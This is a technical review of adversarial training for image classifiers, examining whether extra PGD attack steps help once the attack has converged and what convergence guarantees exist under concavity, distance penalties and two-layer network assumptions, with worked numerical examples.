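# Do more attack steps keep improving adversarial training once the attack has converged, and does convergence make training stable?

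## The training problem and what it means for the attack to converge

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resistant to inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label to an image x (a list of pixel values). Ordinary training sets a classifier's parameters θ, the adjustable numbers its answers depend on, by lowering a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the model gives the true label y a low probability. It does this by gradient descent, which computes the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, then steps the opposite way.

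The same calculus can be applied to the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) held a trained network fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that worked and was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, alterations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to 0%, while random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%.

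An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the model gets wrong, even though it gets x right and the perturbation δ is small. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. Image research usually measures δ in the ℓ∞ norm, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to 8 points on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as two nested optimisations:

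minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximisation, which the attack tries to solve with the model held fixed. The trainer tries to solve the outer minimisation by choosing θ to make the average of those maxima small. If ρ(θ) is close to zero, no allowed perturbation does much damage. Many rival defences have failed under closer testing, and Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, still treat this formulation as the standard for judging new ones.

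Researchers score the trained model by its robust accuracy, ideally the share of test images it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking every perturbation is computationally intractable. In practice, researchers run a particular attack and measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

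### One training update

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as a linear function of the input near x. A linear function rises most within the budget when every pixel moves the full distance ε in its own uphill direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

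Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier in the ordinary way, and one such step with ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) )

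The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. The attack increases the loss L, but it is called "descent" because climbing L is the same as descending −L. With PGD as the attack, one training update runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled inputs and hold θ fixed.
2. Start each perturbation at zero or at a random point inside the budget.
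3. Apply the PGD step K times to each input.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed inputs, treating them as ordinary training data, and take one descent step on θ.

The model changes slightly after each batch, so the attack starts afresh on the next one. Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth enough, but neural networks do not strictly meet these conditions. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the parameter update misleading, but say practitioners usually stop the attack early anyway.

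Each attack step needs its own gradient computation, so Johnson and Rim estimate that training with K steps takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 for digits, with a budget of 0.3, and 7 steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. K steps of size α can change a pixel by at most Kα, so an attack that starts at a random point needs Kα ≥ 2ε to be able to reach every point within a budget of ε. The CIFAR-10 attack's seven steps cover at most 14 of the 16 units this requires.

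### A linear model, where one step is enough

For a linear classifier, one FGSM step maximizes the loss within the attack budget, so further steps cannot raise it. Take a classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and no constant term, and an input x = (1, 1) with label y = +1. Its margin, y(w·x), is 2 − 1 = 1, and a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), here about 0.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a negative multiple of w, so its signs are (−1, +1). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, FGSM moves the input to (0.75, 1.25). The margin falls to 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25 and the loss rises to about 0.576.

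PGD with steps of 0.1 gets to the same place more slowly.

| PGD steps | Perturbed input | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| 1 | (0.90, 1.10) | 0.70 | 0.403 |
| 2 | (0.80, 1.20) | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| 3 | (0.75, 1.25) | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| 4 or more | (0.75, 1.25) | 0.25 | 0.576 |

The third step would overshoot to (0.70, 1.30), and the projection clips it. No later step can do better, for a reason that holds for every linear model. With a constant term b, the margin after a perturbation δ is

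y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

The perturbation enters only through the last term, a sum of contributions y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Since no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, each contribution is at least −ε|wᵢ|, and the choice δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ) attains that bound in every coordinate at once. Adding up gives

worst margin = clean margin − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example this is 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25. The logistic loss falls as the margin grows, so the smallest margin gives the largest loss, and FGSM has solved the inner maximisation exactly.

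Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, state the result for any norm on the perturbation, replacing ‖w‖₁ with the dual norm, which is the largest value w·δ can take when δ has length 1. With a Euclidean budget of 0.25, the dual norm is also Euclidean, and the worst margin in the example would be 1 − 0.25 × √5, or about 0.44. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that PGD reduces to FGSM for linear models under an ℓ∞ budget.

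The term ε‖w‖₁ sums over all the pixels, so changes too small to see in each pixel can together shift the margin by a large amount. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

One descent step on w gives a larger worst margin when the parameter gradient is taken at the perturbed input rather than the clean one. With a step size of 1, the gradient at the clean input leads to w ≈ (2.27, −0.73), whose worst margin is about 0.79. The gradient at the perturbed input leads to w ≈ (2.33, −0.45), whose worst margin is about 1.18, and it shrinks the second weight faster because the attack exploits that weight.

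If that weight crosses zero during further training, the best perturbation of the second coordinate jumps from +0.25 to −0.25, and the gradient that the trainer follows jumps too. The exact worst-case loss therefore has a kink at that point. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) notes that, in general, taking a maximum inside the objective makes it non-differentiable. Ribeiro and colleagues show how this weakens the convergence guarantee for linear models. Plain gradient descent with exact FGSM attacks has an error bound that shrinks only like 1/√k after k iterations, while their smooth reformulation of the same problem achieves 1/k.

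### When has an attack converged?

For a neural network, the input gradient changes direction from one input to another and the loss has many local peaks, so "the attack has converged" can mean three different things.

The weakest meaning of convergence is a plateau, where further steps no longer raise the loss noticeably. Researchers usually observe this, and Mądry and colleagues saw it after a small number of PGD steps. But a flat loss curve may only show that the attack is stuck. Suppose δ is a single number with a budget of 0.25 and the loss is −(δ − 0.05)², which peaks at δ = 0.05. Starting from zero, signed steps of 0.1 alternate between 0.1 and 0 forever. The loss is −0.0025 at both points, so the curve is flat even though the attack never reaches the peak. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*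 that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. In their runs of PGD with momentum on image classifiers, the loss tended to level off at suboptimal values whatever the step size.

Doldo and colleagues found that PGD on robust images often returns to a perturbation it has already visited. Each step depends only on the current perturbation, so the attack must then repeat the same sequence. The cycles they observed lay on the boundary of the budget, where the gradient step moves the perturbation outward and the projection brings it back. Extra steps in such a cycle produce no new perturbations, even though the attack has not converged to a single point.

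A stricter meaning is that the attack has reached a stationary point, a perturbation that no small allowed change improves to first order. The size of the gradient is a poor test for this. In the linear example the gradient at the final point is larger than it was at the start, and only the budget prevents further progress. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which takes the budget into account:

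FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g, where g is the input gradient at x + δ.

The first term is the largest inner product with the gradient that any allowed perturbation can have, and the second is the inner product for the current perturbation, so FOSC is never negative. It is zero when the gradient vanishes inside the budget, or when every pixel is at its limit in the direction that increases the loss. Along the PGD path in the table, FOSC falls from 0.202 to 0.149, 0.060 and then 0. In the cycling example, it alternates between 0.025 and 0.035 and never reaches zero, which shows that the plateau there is not convergence.

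In the strongest sense, an attack has converged when it has found the global maximum, the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. The min-max objective is defined using this maximum, but in general there is no quick way to verify that an attack has found it. In their survey *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain that projected gradient methods are guaranteed to reach stationary points under mild conditions, but that finding the global solution of a general min-max problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found final losses close together, but they concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist.

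For a differentiable loss, a global maximum is always stationary, and PGD that lands exactly on a stationary point of the kind FOSC detects stays there. The converse of each statement is false. The linear model doesn't show the difference between the three kinds of convergence because its gradient never changes direction, so all three occur at step 3.

Liang and colleagues found that the number of steps an attack needs varies from image to image, so a fixed K can be too many for one image in a batch and too few for another. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), which lists non-convergence as a failure in its own right, also found that many attack programs return the last perturbation even when an earlier one fooled the model and the last one does not.

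### Gains and stability

Suppose an attack with K steps has converged in one of these senses and someone doubles K. The extra steps could raise the loss on a fixed model, or training with them could produce a more robust model. Measuring the first effect requires freezing one model and running attacks of different lengths against it. Measuring the second requires training a separate model for each K and testing them all with the same strong attack. If each model is tested only with the attack it was trained on, the two effects can't be separated, because a model trained with a weak attack also gets an easier test.

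The attack's loss and the gradient used for training can change separately, because the trainer uses the parameter gradient at the perturbed inputs and never uses the loss value directly. Extra steps may raise the loss a little and leave that gradient almost unchanged, or they may move the perturbation to a different place with the same loss and a different gradient. The attack's loss is also not a dependable measure of robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked 20-step PGD attacks on two adversarially trained models whose average final losses differed by only 0.052, and concluded that average loss does not reliably separate stronger models from weaker ones.

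Stability also has several meanings. Optimisation stability means that the worst-case training loss falls steadily. A run can look stable in this sense when measured with the weak attack it trains on, and still suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which the model quickly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Johnson and Rim name this as a known hazard of single-step methods. Algorithmic stability is high if replacing one training example changes the trained model very little, and it is relevant to whether robustness carries over to new inputs.

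A converged attack should plausibly help with at least the first of these, because if the inner maximum is exact, the trainer is minimising one fixed function, ρ(θ). If the attack and the trainer instead take turns with one small step each, neither is solving a fixed problem, and Razaviyayn and colleagues show that such a scheme moves away from the solution even for f(x, y) = xy. However, the trainer's gradient can still jump when the attack is exact, as it does at the kink in the linear example.

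We can ask two questions about any given model and attack. Once the loss has plateaued, or the perturbation has reached a stationary point or the global maximum, does training with more attack steps raise robust accuracy under a common test attack? And does convergence in any of these senses ensure that the worst-case loss falls steadily, prevent sudden collapse, or keep sensitivity to single training examples low?

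## Loss surfaces made concave by a distance penalty

Both questions have proved answers when the attack's objective is strongly concave, meaning it curves downward by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. Such a function has only one stationary point, the global maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size approaches it at a known rate. A neural network's loss is not generally strongly concave, but Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtained a strongly concave objective by changing what the attack maximises.

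In place of the hard budget ε, Sinha and colleagues let the attack move an input x₀ any distance, but subtract a penalty that grows with the distance. In its simplest form the inner maximisation becomes

φ(θ, x₀) = max over x of [ L(θ, x, y) − (γ/2)‖x − x₀‖² ]

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and γ sets how heavily distance counts. The trainer lowers F(θ), the average of φ over the training data. Nobody fixes the size of the perturbation in advance. It depends on how steeply the loss rises around each input, and the researcher measures it afterwards.

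Training on φ still limits the damage under a hard budget. Since φ is a maximum, the loss at any input within distance r of x₀ is at most φ + γr²/2. Sinha and colleagues also prove that the penalised problem is the dual of a worst case over all data distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance measures how far, on average, data must move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary in that problem has a single budget for the entire dataset and can use more of it on the inputs that are easiest to damage.

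### Where the concavity comes from

Let S be the smoothness constant of the loss, so the input gradient changes between any two inputs by at most S times the distance between them. If the loss has second derivatives, its curvature along any straight line lies between −S and S. The penalty term has curvature γ along every line, so subtracting it gives an objective with curvature between −(γ + S) and −(γ − S). If γ is larger than S, both bounds are negative, and the objective is strongly concave with μ = γ − S.

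If S = 9 and γ = 10, the objective curves downward by between 1 and 19 in every direction. With γ = 30, the range is 21 to 39. With γ = 5, the objective could curve upward by as much as 4 somewhere, so the argument no longer rules out separate peaks.

The argument holds for a loss of any shape, provided S is finite. For instance, the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input, but its curvature is at most ‖w‖²/4. For the earlier classifier with weights (2, −1), this limit is 1.25, so any γ above 1.25 makes the penalized objective strongly concave.

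### How quickly extra steps lose their value

Plain gradient ascent adds the gradient of the objective, times a step size, to the current input. With a step size of 1/(γ + S), each step multiplies the remaining distance to the maximum by 1 − c/(γ + S) in a direction where the objective curves downward by c. Progress is slowest when c has its smallest value, γ − S.

For S = 9 and γ = 10, the slowest factor is 1 − 1/19, so each step is guaranteed to remove only about 5% of the remaining distance, and about 43 steps cut it tenfold. For γ = 30, the factor is 1 − 21/39, or 0.46, and about 3 steps cut the distance tenfold. A hundredfold cut takes twice as many steps. The objective approaches its maximum value faster than the distance shrinks, because the remaining gap in the objective is roughly proportional to the square of the distance near the maximum.

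With a longer step of 1/γ, the next input is simply x₀ + ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)/γ. By the definition of S, each such step multiplies the distance by at most S/γ, so reducing it tenfold takes about 22 steps for γ = 10 and 2 for γ = 30. The table shows this rule applied to the linear classifier, starting from the input (1, 1), with γ = 2.5 and so S/γ = 1/2.

| Attack steps | Perturbed input | Distance to the maximum | Penalised objective | Gain from the last step |
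|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.000, 1.000) | 0.447 | 0.3133 | – |
| 1 | (0.785, 1.108) | 0.207 | 0.4162 | 0.1030 |
| 2 | (0.691, 1.155) | 0.102 | 0.4367 | 0.0205 |
| 3 | (0.645, 1.177) | 0.051 | 0.4415 | 0.0049 |
| 4 | (0.623, 1.189) | 0.025 | 0.4427 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | (0.611, 1.194) | 0.013 | 0.4430 | 0.0003 |
| Limit | (0.600, 1.200) | 0 | 0.4431 | – |

Unlike PGD under the hard budget, the penalised attack never exactly reaches the maximum. Each step halves the remaining distance to it, and soon each step gains only about a quarter as much as the one before.

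The rate holds only if each step uses the gradient itself rather than only its sign. PGD's signed steps do not shrink near a maximum, and in the one-dimensional example they cycled forever even though the loss is strongly concave.

### What the training guarantee covers

An attack that stops after K steps leaves some shortfall τ between the objective it reached and the true maximum. Sinha and colleagues prove that after T updates of the model,

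average of E‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ σ√(8BΔ/T) + 2C²τ/(γ − S)

The left side is the expected squared gradient of the penalised training loss, averaged over the updates. On the right, σ² bounds the variance of the gradients computed from randomly drawn examples, Δ is how far F starts above its lowest value, and B is the smoothness constant of F with respect to the parameters. C is the cross-smoothness constant, which bounds how much the parameter gradient changes when the input moves. The theorem requires a loss with these smoothness constants, γ > S, and a fixed training step size chosen to suit T.

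A small gradient means that training has come close to a stationary point of F, which may not be the best model. The first term on the right shrinks as training goes on, but the second stays constant as long as the attack falls short of the maximum by the same amount. Sinha and colleagues conclude that approximate maximisation has limited effects.

The number of attack steps worth taking depends on both terms. Training for a hundred times as many updates shrinks the first term tenfold. For the second term to shrink equally, τ must also fall tenfold, which requires the distance to the maximum to fall by a factor of about 3.2. With S = 9 and the cautious step size, that takes about 21 extra attack steps per update for γ = 10, and only one or two for γ = 30. Further steps reduce the second term when it is already small compared with the first.

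Strong concavity also removes the kink that appeared in the linear example when a weight crossed zero. With the penalty, the best perturbation of each coordinate is proportional to its weight and passes smoothly through zero. In general, if the parameters move by some small amount, the maximising input moves by at most C/(γ − S) times as much (using C for both cross terms). F is therefore differentiable, its gradient is the parameter gradient at the maximising input, and

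B = P + C²/(γ − S)

where P is the smoothness constant in the parameters for a fixed input. Gradient descent on the full dataset, with exact attacks and a step size of at most 1/B, then lowers the worst-case loss steadily until the gradient vanishes. With random batches, single updates can still raise it. As γ falls towards S, B grows without limit and the trainer needs smaller and smaller steps, so a heavier penalty makes both optimisations easier.

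### The price of a larger penalty

At the maximum, the gradient of the loss exactly balances the gradient of the penalty, so

‖x − x₀‖ = ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖ / γ.

A larger γ therefore trains the model on smaller perturbations. In the linear example, the attack moves the input a distance of 0.447 when γ = 2.5, but only 0.152 when γ = 5. A heavily penalised attack is fast partly because the point it searches for is closer to the original input.

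The hard-budget bound φ + γr²/2 is also tightest when r is near the distance that the attack moves the input. For the linear classifier with γ = 2.5, the bound is 0.693 at r = 0.447, which equals the worst loss at that distance. At r = 0.25, the bound is 0.521, while the worst loss is 0.497.

On MNIST handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues ran 15 attack steps per update and compared their method with FGSM and PGD training. Their method matched or beat the others against small perturbations. When they trained and tested with larger perturbations, it did worse than the others against strong attacks, especially those under an ℓ∞ budget. They describe their method as a heuristic, like the others, for large perturbations.

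The choice of norm also matters, because the proof needs a penalty that adds curvature in every direction, as squared Euclidean distance does. Most image research uses ℓ∞ budgets, but squared ℓ∞ distance depends only on the coordinate that has moved furthest, so small changes to the others leave the penalty unchanged. Sinha and colleagues tried an ℓ∞ version with a different attack algorithm, but their guarantee does not cover it.

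### The same guarantee under a hard budget

Wang and colleagues keep the hard ℓ∞ budget and prove a similar theorem by assuming the loss is concave instead of adding a penalty to make it concave. They make three assumptions.

1. The parameter gradient changes smoothly with the parameters and with the input, and the input gradient changes smoothly with the parameters.
2. Within the budget around every training input, the loss itself is strongly concave with some constant μ.
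3. The gradients from random batches have variance at most σ².

Suppose every training perturbation has a FOSC value of at most δ, where zero means a stationary point. Their Theorem 1 then states that

average of E‖∇ρ(θ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(BΔ/T) + 2C²δ/μ

where ρ is the hard-budget training loss, Δ is now the starting excess of ρ, and B has the same form as before with μ in place of γ − S. The theorem also needs T to be at least ΔB/σ² and a matching step size.

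The second term comes from bounding the distance between x̂, the input that the attack returns, and x*, the true maximum. Strong concavity implies that μ‖x̂ − x*‖² is at most the inner product of ∇L(x*) − ∇L(x̂) with x̂ − x*. The part that contains ∇L(x*) cannot be positive, because no allowed move away from x* raises the loss to first order. The part that contains ∇L(x̂) is at most δ, by the definition of FOSC. So x̂ lies within √(δ/μ) of x*, and the error in the parameter gradient is at most C√(δ/μ). Squaring that error and accounting for how errors add up over the updates gives 2C²δ/μ.

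Lowering δ has little effect once this floor is small compared with the term that depends on T. If C and μ are both 1 and that term has fallen to 0.04, the bound is 0.08 at δ = 0.02. Cutting δ to 0.002 lowers the bound by 45%, to 0.044. Another tenfold cut lowers it by a further 8%, to 0.0404. Even an exact attack can't lower the bound below 0.04 at that point in training, and halving the term that depends on T takes four times as many updates.

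The bound also doesn't cover robust accuracy on new images, because it applies only to the gradient of the training loss. Wang and colleagues used the theorem to support a schedule that starts with loosely converged attacks and requires closer convergence as training proceeds.

*Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same three assumptions for a schedule that raises the number of attack steps during training. Its floor is 5C²δ², but δ here is the largest distance between a perturbed input and the original. This floor depends on how far the attack moves the input, and solving the inner maximisation more exactly does not necessarily lower it.

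### Piecewise-linear networks break the assumption

Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Each unit is either on or off, and the network computes a linear function plus a constant across inputs that share the same on/off pattern. The input space therefore divides into linear regions, and within each one the usual training loss curves upward or is flat, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues assume.

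To see why, let zⱼ be the network's score for class j and pⱼ the probability it assigns to that class. The cross-entropy loss is

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y.

If the scores move in a direction v, the second derivative of the loss is

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ)².

This is the variance of vⱼ when class j is drawn with probability pⱼ, so it is never negative. Inside a linear region the scores are z = Ax + b, so moving the input in a direction u moves the scores in the direction Au. The second derivative along u is then the variance of the entries of Au under the same probabilities, which is also never negative.

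Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) prove this result for ReLU networks at almost every input in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives the same factorisation into a score part and a network part. Yao and colleagues think the result helps the attacker, because without downward curvature the loss has no saddle points inside a region to slow an attack that uses second derivatives. The result also means that no positive μ can satisfy the second assumption of the convergence theorem.

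Within the region, the loss is also exactly linear in most input directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the classifier outputs 10 scores. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss can curve in at most 9 independent directions and is linear in the other 3,063.

Where the loss is strongly concave, a suitably sized gradient step brings two attack paths closer together, but where the loss curves upward, a step moves them apart, by the largest factor in the most curved directions. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derive the multi-step perturbation on a ReLU network and find that it grows mainly along the few directions of greatest curvature.

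A distance penalty does not make the objective concave for ReLU networks in general, because the gradient can jump at the border between two regions, so no finite S bounds how fast it changes. For example, two ReLU units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If the loss rises like |x| around x₀ = 0, the penalised objective is |x| − (γ/2)x², which has two equal peaks at 1/γ and −1/γ however large γ is. Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst input perturbation for a ReLU network within a box-shaped budget is NP-hard in general.

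The jumps also affect the first assumption. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) adds constants to the smoothness conditions for ReLU networks to allow for gradients that change abruptly over tiny distances. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) makes the same adjustment and concludes that non-smooth activations make the loss surface of adversarial training rougher. Wang and colleagues defend their smoothness assumption by citing work which shows that very wide ReLU networks are nearly smooth, but this does not show that the loss surface curves downward.

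The proof, with the specific rate and floor it gives, doesn't apply to ReLU networks, but attacks on them may still converge, because strong concavity is sufficient for fast convergence but not necessary. The linear classifier's loss curves upward everywhere, and one FGSM step still finds its exact maximum. The same is true of a ReLU network whose gradient keeps the same signs across the whole budget.

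*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst-case loss without assuming that the loss is smooth or concave. The bound uses the smallest concave curve that lies above a plot of how much the loss grows with distance. It gives an upper limit on the damage an attack could do, but it does not ensure that gradient ascent finds the damaging input.

### Small budgets and smooth activations

Wang and colleagues support their concavity assumption by citing the relation between hard-budget training and the distributional problem that Sinha and colleagues study. But that relation makes the loss minus a distance penalty concave, whereas the assumption is about the loss alone. They also remark that the inner maximisation becomes more concave and easier to solve as ε shrinks. It does become easier for a differentiable loss, which is closer to linear over a smaller region. But shrinking ε does not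 change the curvature at the clean input, so a loss that curves upward there is not strongly concave for any ε.

There is a better version of the defence, and it needs only the penalised objective to be concave. Suppose the penalised attack, with γ > S, ends at exactly distance ε from x₀. Every other input within a Euclidean budget of ε has an equal or smaller penalty. If one of them had a higher loss, its penalised objective would be higher too, which contradicts the maximum. The penalised attack has therefore solved the hard-budget problem exactly. Since the distance is ‖∇ₓL‖/γ, the condition γ > S is the same as

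ε < ‖∇ₓL‖ / S

with the gradient taken at the solution. Small budgets help to meet this condition, and smooth activations keep S finite. In the linear example, a Euclidean budget of 0.25 corresponds to γ ≈ 3.5, well above the 1.25 required.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) proves a result of this kind for the difference between two class scores, and computes guaranteed curvature limits for networks with smooth activations. With a companion condition, the method could find the provably closest adversarial example for 44.17% of MNIST cases with a two-layer network, 22.59% with three layers and 19.53% with four. Deep networks trained without controlling curvature can have very large limits, which make the guarantees weak. Adding the limit to the training loss lowered it with little or no reduction in performance.

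*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) relies on even weaker assumptions. If the hard-budget maximum lies strictly inside the budget and the loss curves downward there by at least c, small parameter changes move that maximum smoothly, and the training loss has a local smoothness constant of P + C²/c. This result requires a smooth loss and fails if the attack switches to a different peak between updates. A smaller c gives a larger constant, so a defence that flattens the loss around each input can make the training loss less smooth in the parameters.

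Few papers measure the curvature directly. Sinha and colleagues trained on MNIST with a smooth activation called ELU, and they suggest checking the second derivatives at each training image. At their main penalty setting, the penalised objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they halved the penalty weight γ to train against larger perturbations, it was not strongly concave for more than 10% of the data. These figures are for small images of digits and for an objective that includes the penalty.

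Yao and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss, without a distance penalty, with respect to the input for two networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. It ranged from about 0.1 to 12 on training images and from 100 to 704 on test images, depending on the network and batch size. The loss could be strongly concave only if all these values were negative.

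## Two-layer networks attacked through a different loss

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the usual loss is convex in the input, so an attack that maximizes it can't rely on concavity. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) avoided this problem by having the attack maximize a different loss while training still minimizes the usual one. This let them prove how fast PGD converges on a two-layer network and how robust the trained network becomes.

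### The reflected loss

The network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which output t for a positive input t and λt for a negative one, with λ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the hidden weights W. The margin is z = y·f(x), where f(x) is the network's output.

The classification error is 1 when z is negative and 0 otherwise, which gives gradient methods nothing to follow. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) has a gradient, and up to a constant factor it lies above the classification error everywhere. An upper bound suits the trainer, because pushing it down also limits the error. An attack that pushes an upper bound up has no such assurance that the error rises. Mianjy and Arora therefore let the attack maximise a lower bound, which they get by reflecting the logistic loss through the origin:

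reflected loss = −log(1 + e^z)

Both losses fall as z grows, so with two classes the perturbation that gives the smallest margin maximizes both. But the reflected loss is concave in z. Inside a linear region, z is linear in the input, so the reflected loss is also concave in the input there. It stays constant in every direction that leaves z unchanged, so it is not strongly concave.

The two losses also have input gradients of different sizes. Each is the gradient of z multiplied by a factor, whose size is 1/(1 + e^z) for the logistic loss and 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the reflected loss. At a margin of 10, these factors are about 0.000045 and 0.99995. A plain gradient attack on the logistic loss therefore hardly moves an input that the network classifies confidently, while on the reflected loss it takes nearly full-sized steps. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, such as FGSM, take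 the same steps with either loss.

### How close the attack gets

Let p = 1/(1 + e^z), the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Write p* for its value at the best perturbation within a Euclidean budget ε, and p_K for its value at the best point that PGD visits in K steps. If the fixed output weights are ±1/√m for m hidden units, Theorem 3.2 gives

p* ≤ 2p_K + 4ε²/(αK)

where α is the attack's step size. It has two conditions.

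1. The attack follows the gradient of the reflected loss itself, with α at most 1/‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared hidden weights.
2. An effective attack exists, meaning that some allowed perturbation brings the margin down to −β‖W‖ or lower, with β at least 2ε(1 − λ).

The proof tracks the distance between the current input and an effective adversarial input x*. On a linear network, concavity would ensure that each step moves the attack closer to x* until it finds an input nearly as effective. On a leaky ReLU network, some hidden units change slope between the current input and x*, which can introduce error into the linear approximation. The second condition keeps this error to at most half the margin by which x* fools the network, so following the approximation still moves the attack toward x*. The squared distance to x* starts at no more than ε², and dividing this over K steps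 gives the term in ε²/(αK).

Cutting this error term tenfold therefore takes ten times as many steps, whereas under strong concavity it takes only a fixed number of extra steps. The factor of 2 in front of p_K also remains however long the attack runs. If p* is 0.9, the theorem guarantees in the limit only that p_K is at least 0.45, which is not quite enough to guarantee a wrong answer.

### What convergence adds to training

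Theorem 3.4 covers the whole of training. It assumes that a plane through the origin separates the two classes, with every input at least a distance D from it, and that no input is longer than R. The budget ε must be smaller than D. For a target q, and small initial weights, training needs at most about

64(R + ε)² / ((D − ε)²λ²q²)

updates to reach a network whose expected robust error is at most 2q. Robust error here means the share of inputs for which an effective attack exists. Each training attack must run for K ≥ 8ε²/(αq) steps, so for weights of a fixed size, the attack needs on the order of ε²/q steps. The result holds for any number of hidden units. Each update draws a fresh example, so it applies to new inputs as well as those used in training.

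The first part of the proof bounds the average of p under the training attack. It holds for any attack that stays within the budget, including a single gradient step, random noise or no perturbation at all. Because ε is smaller than D, no allowed perturbation carries an input across the separating plane, and every update still turns the weights towards a correct classifier. Low loss under the training attack is therefore no evidence that the attack has converged or that the network would resist a better one.

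The attack's convergence matters in the second part, where Theorem 3.2 turns low training loss into robustness:

robust error ≤ 4 × (average p under the training attack) + 8ε²/(αK)

For example, with a budget of 0.1, ‖W‖ = 1 and α = 1, the last term is 0.08/K. This example also assumes that training has brought the average p down to 0.0025, regardless of the attack's length.

| Attack steps | Part of the bound due to the attack | Bound on robust error |
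|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 80 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.010 |

The first seven extra steps lower the bound by 7 percentage points, and the next 72 lower it by less than 1. Beyond that, only training the model further can lower the bound. The theorem guarantees only that one of the networks produced during training meets the bound, so it doesn't show that optimisation is stable. The loss may rise and fall during training, and the last network may not be the best.

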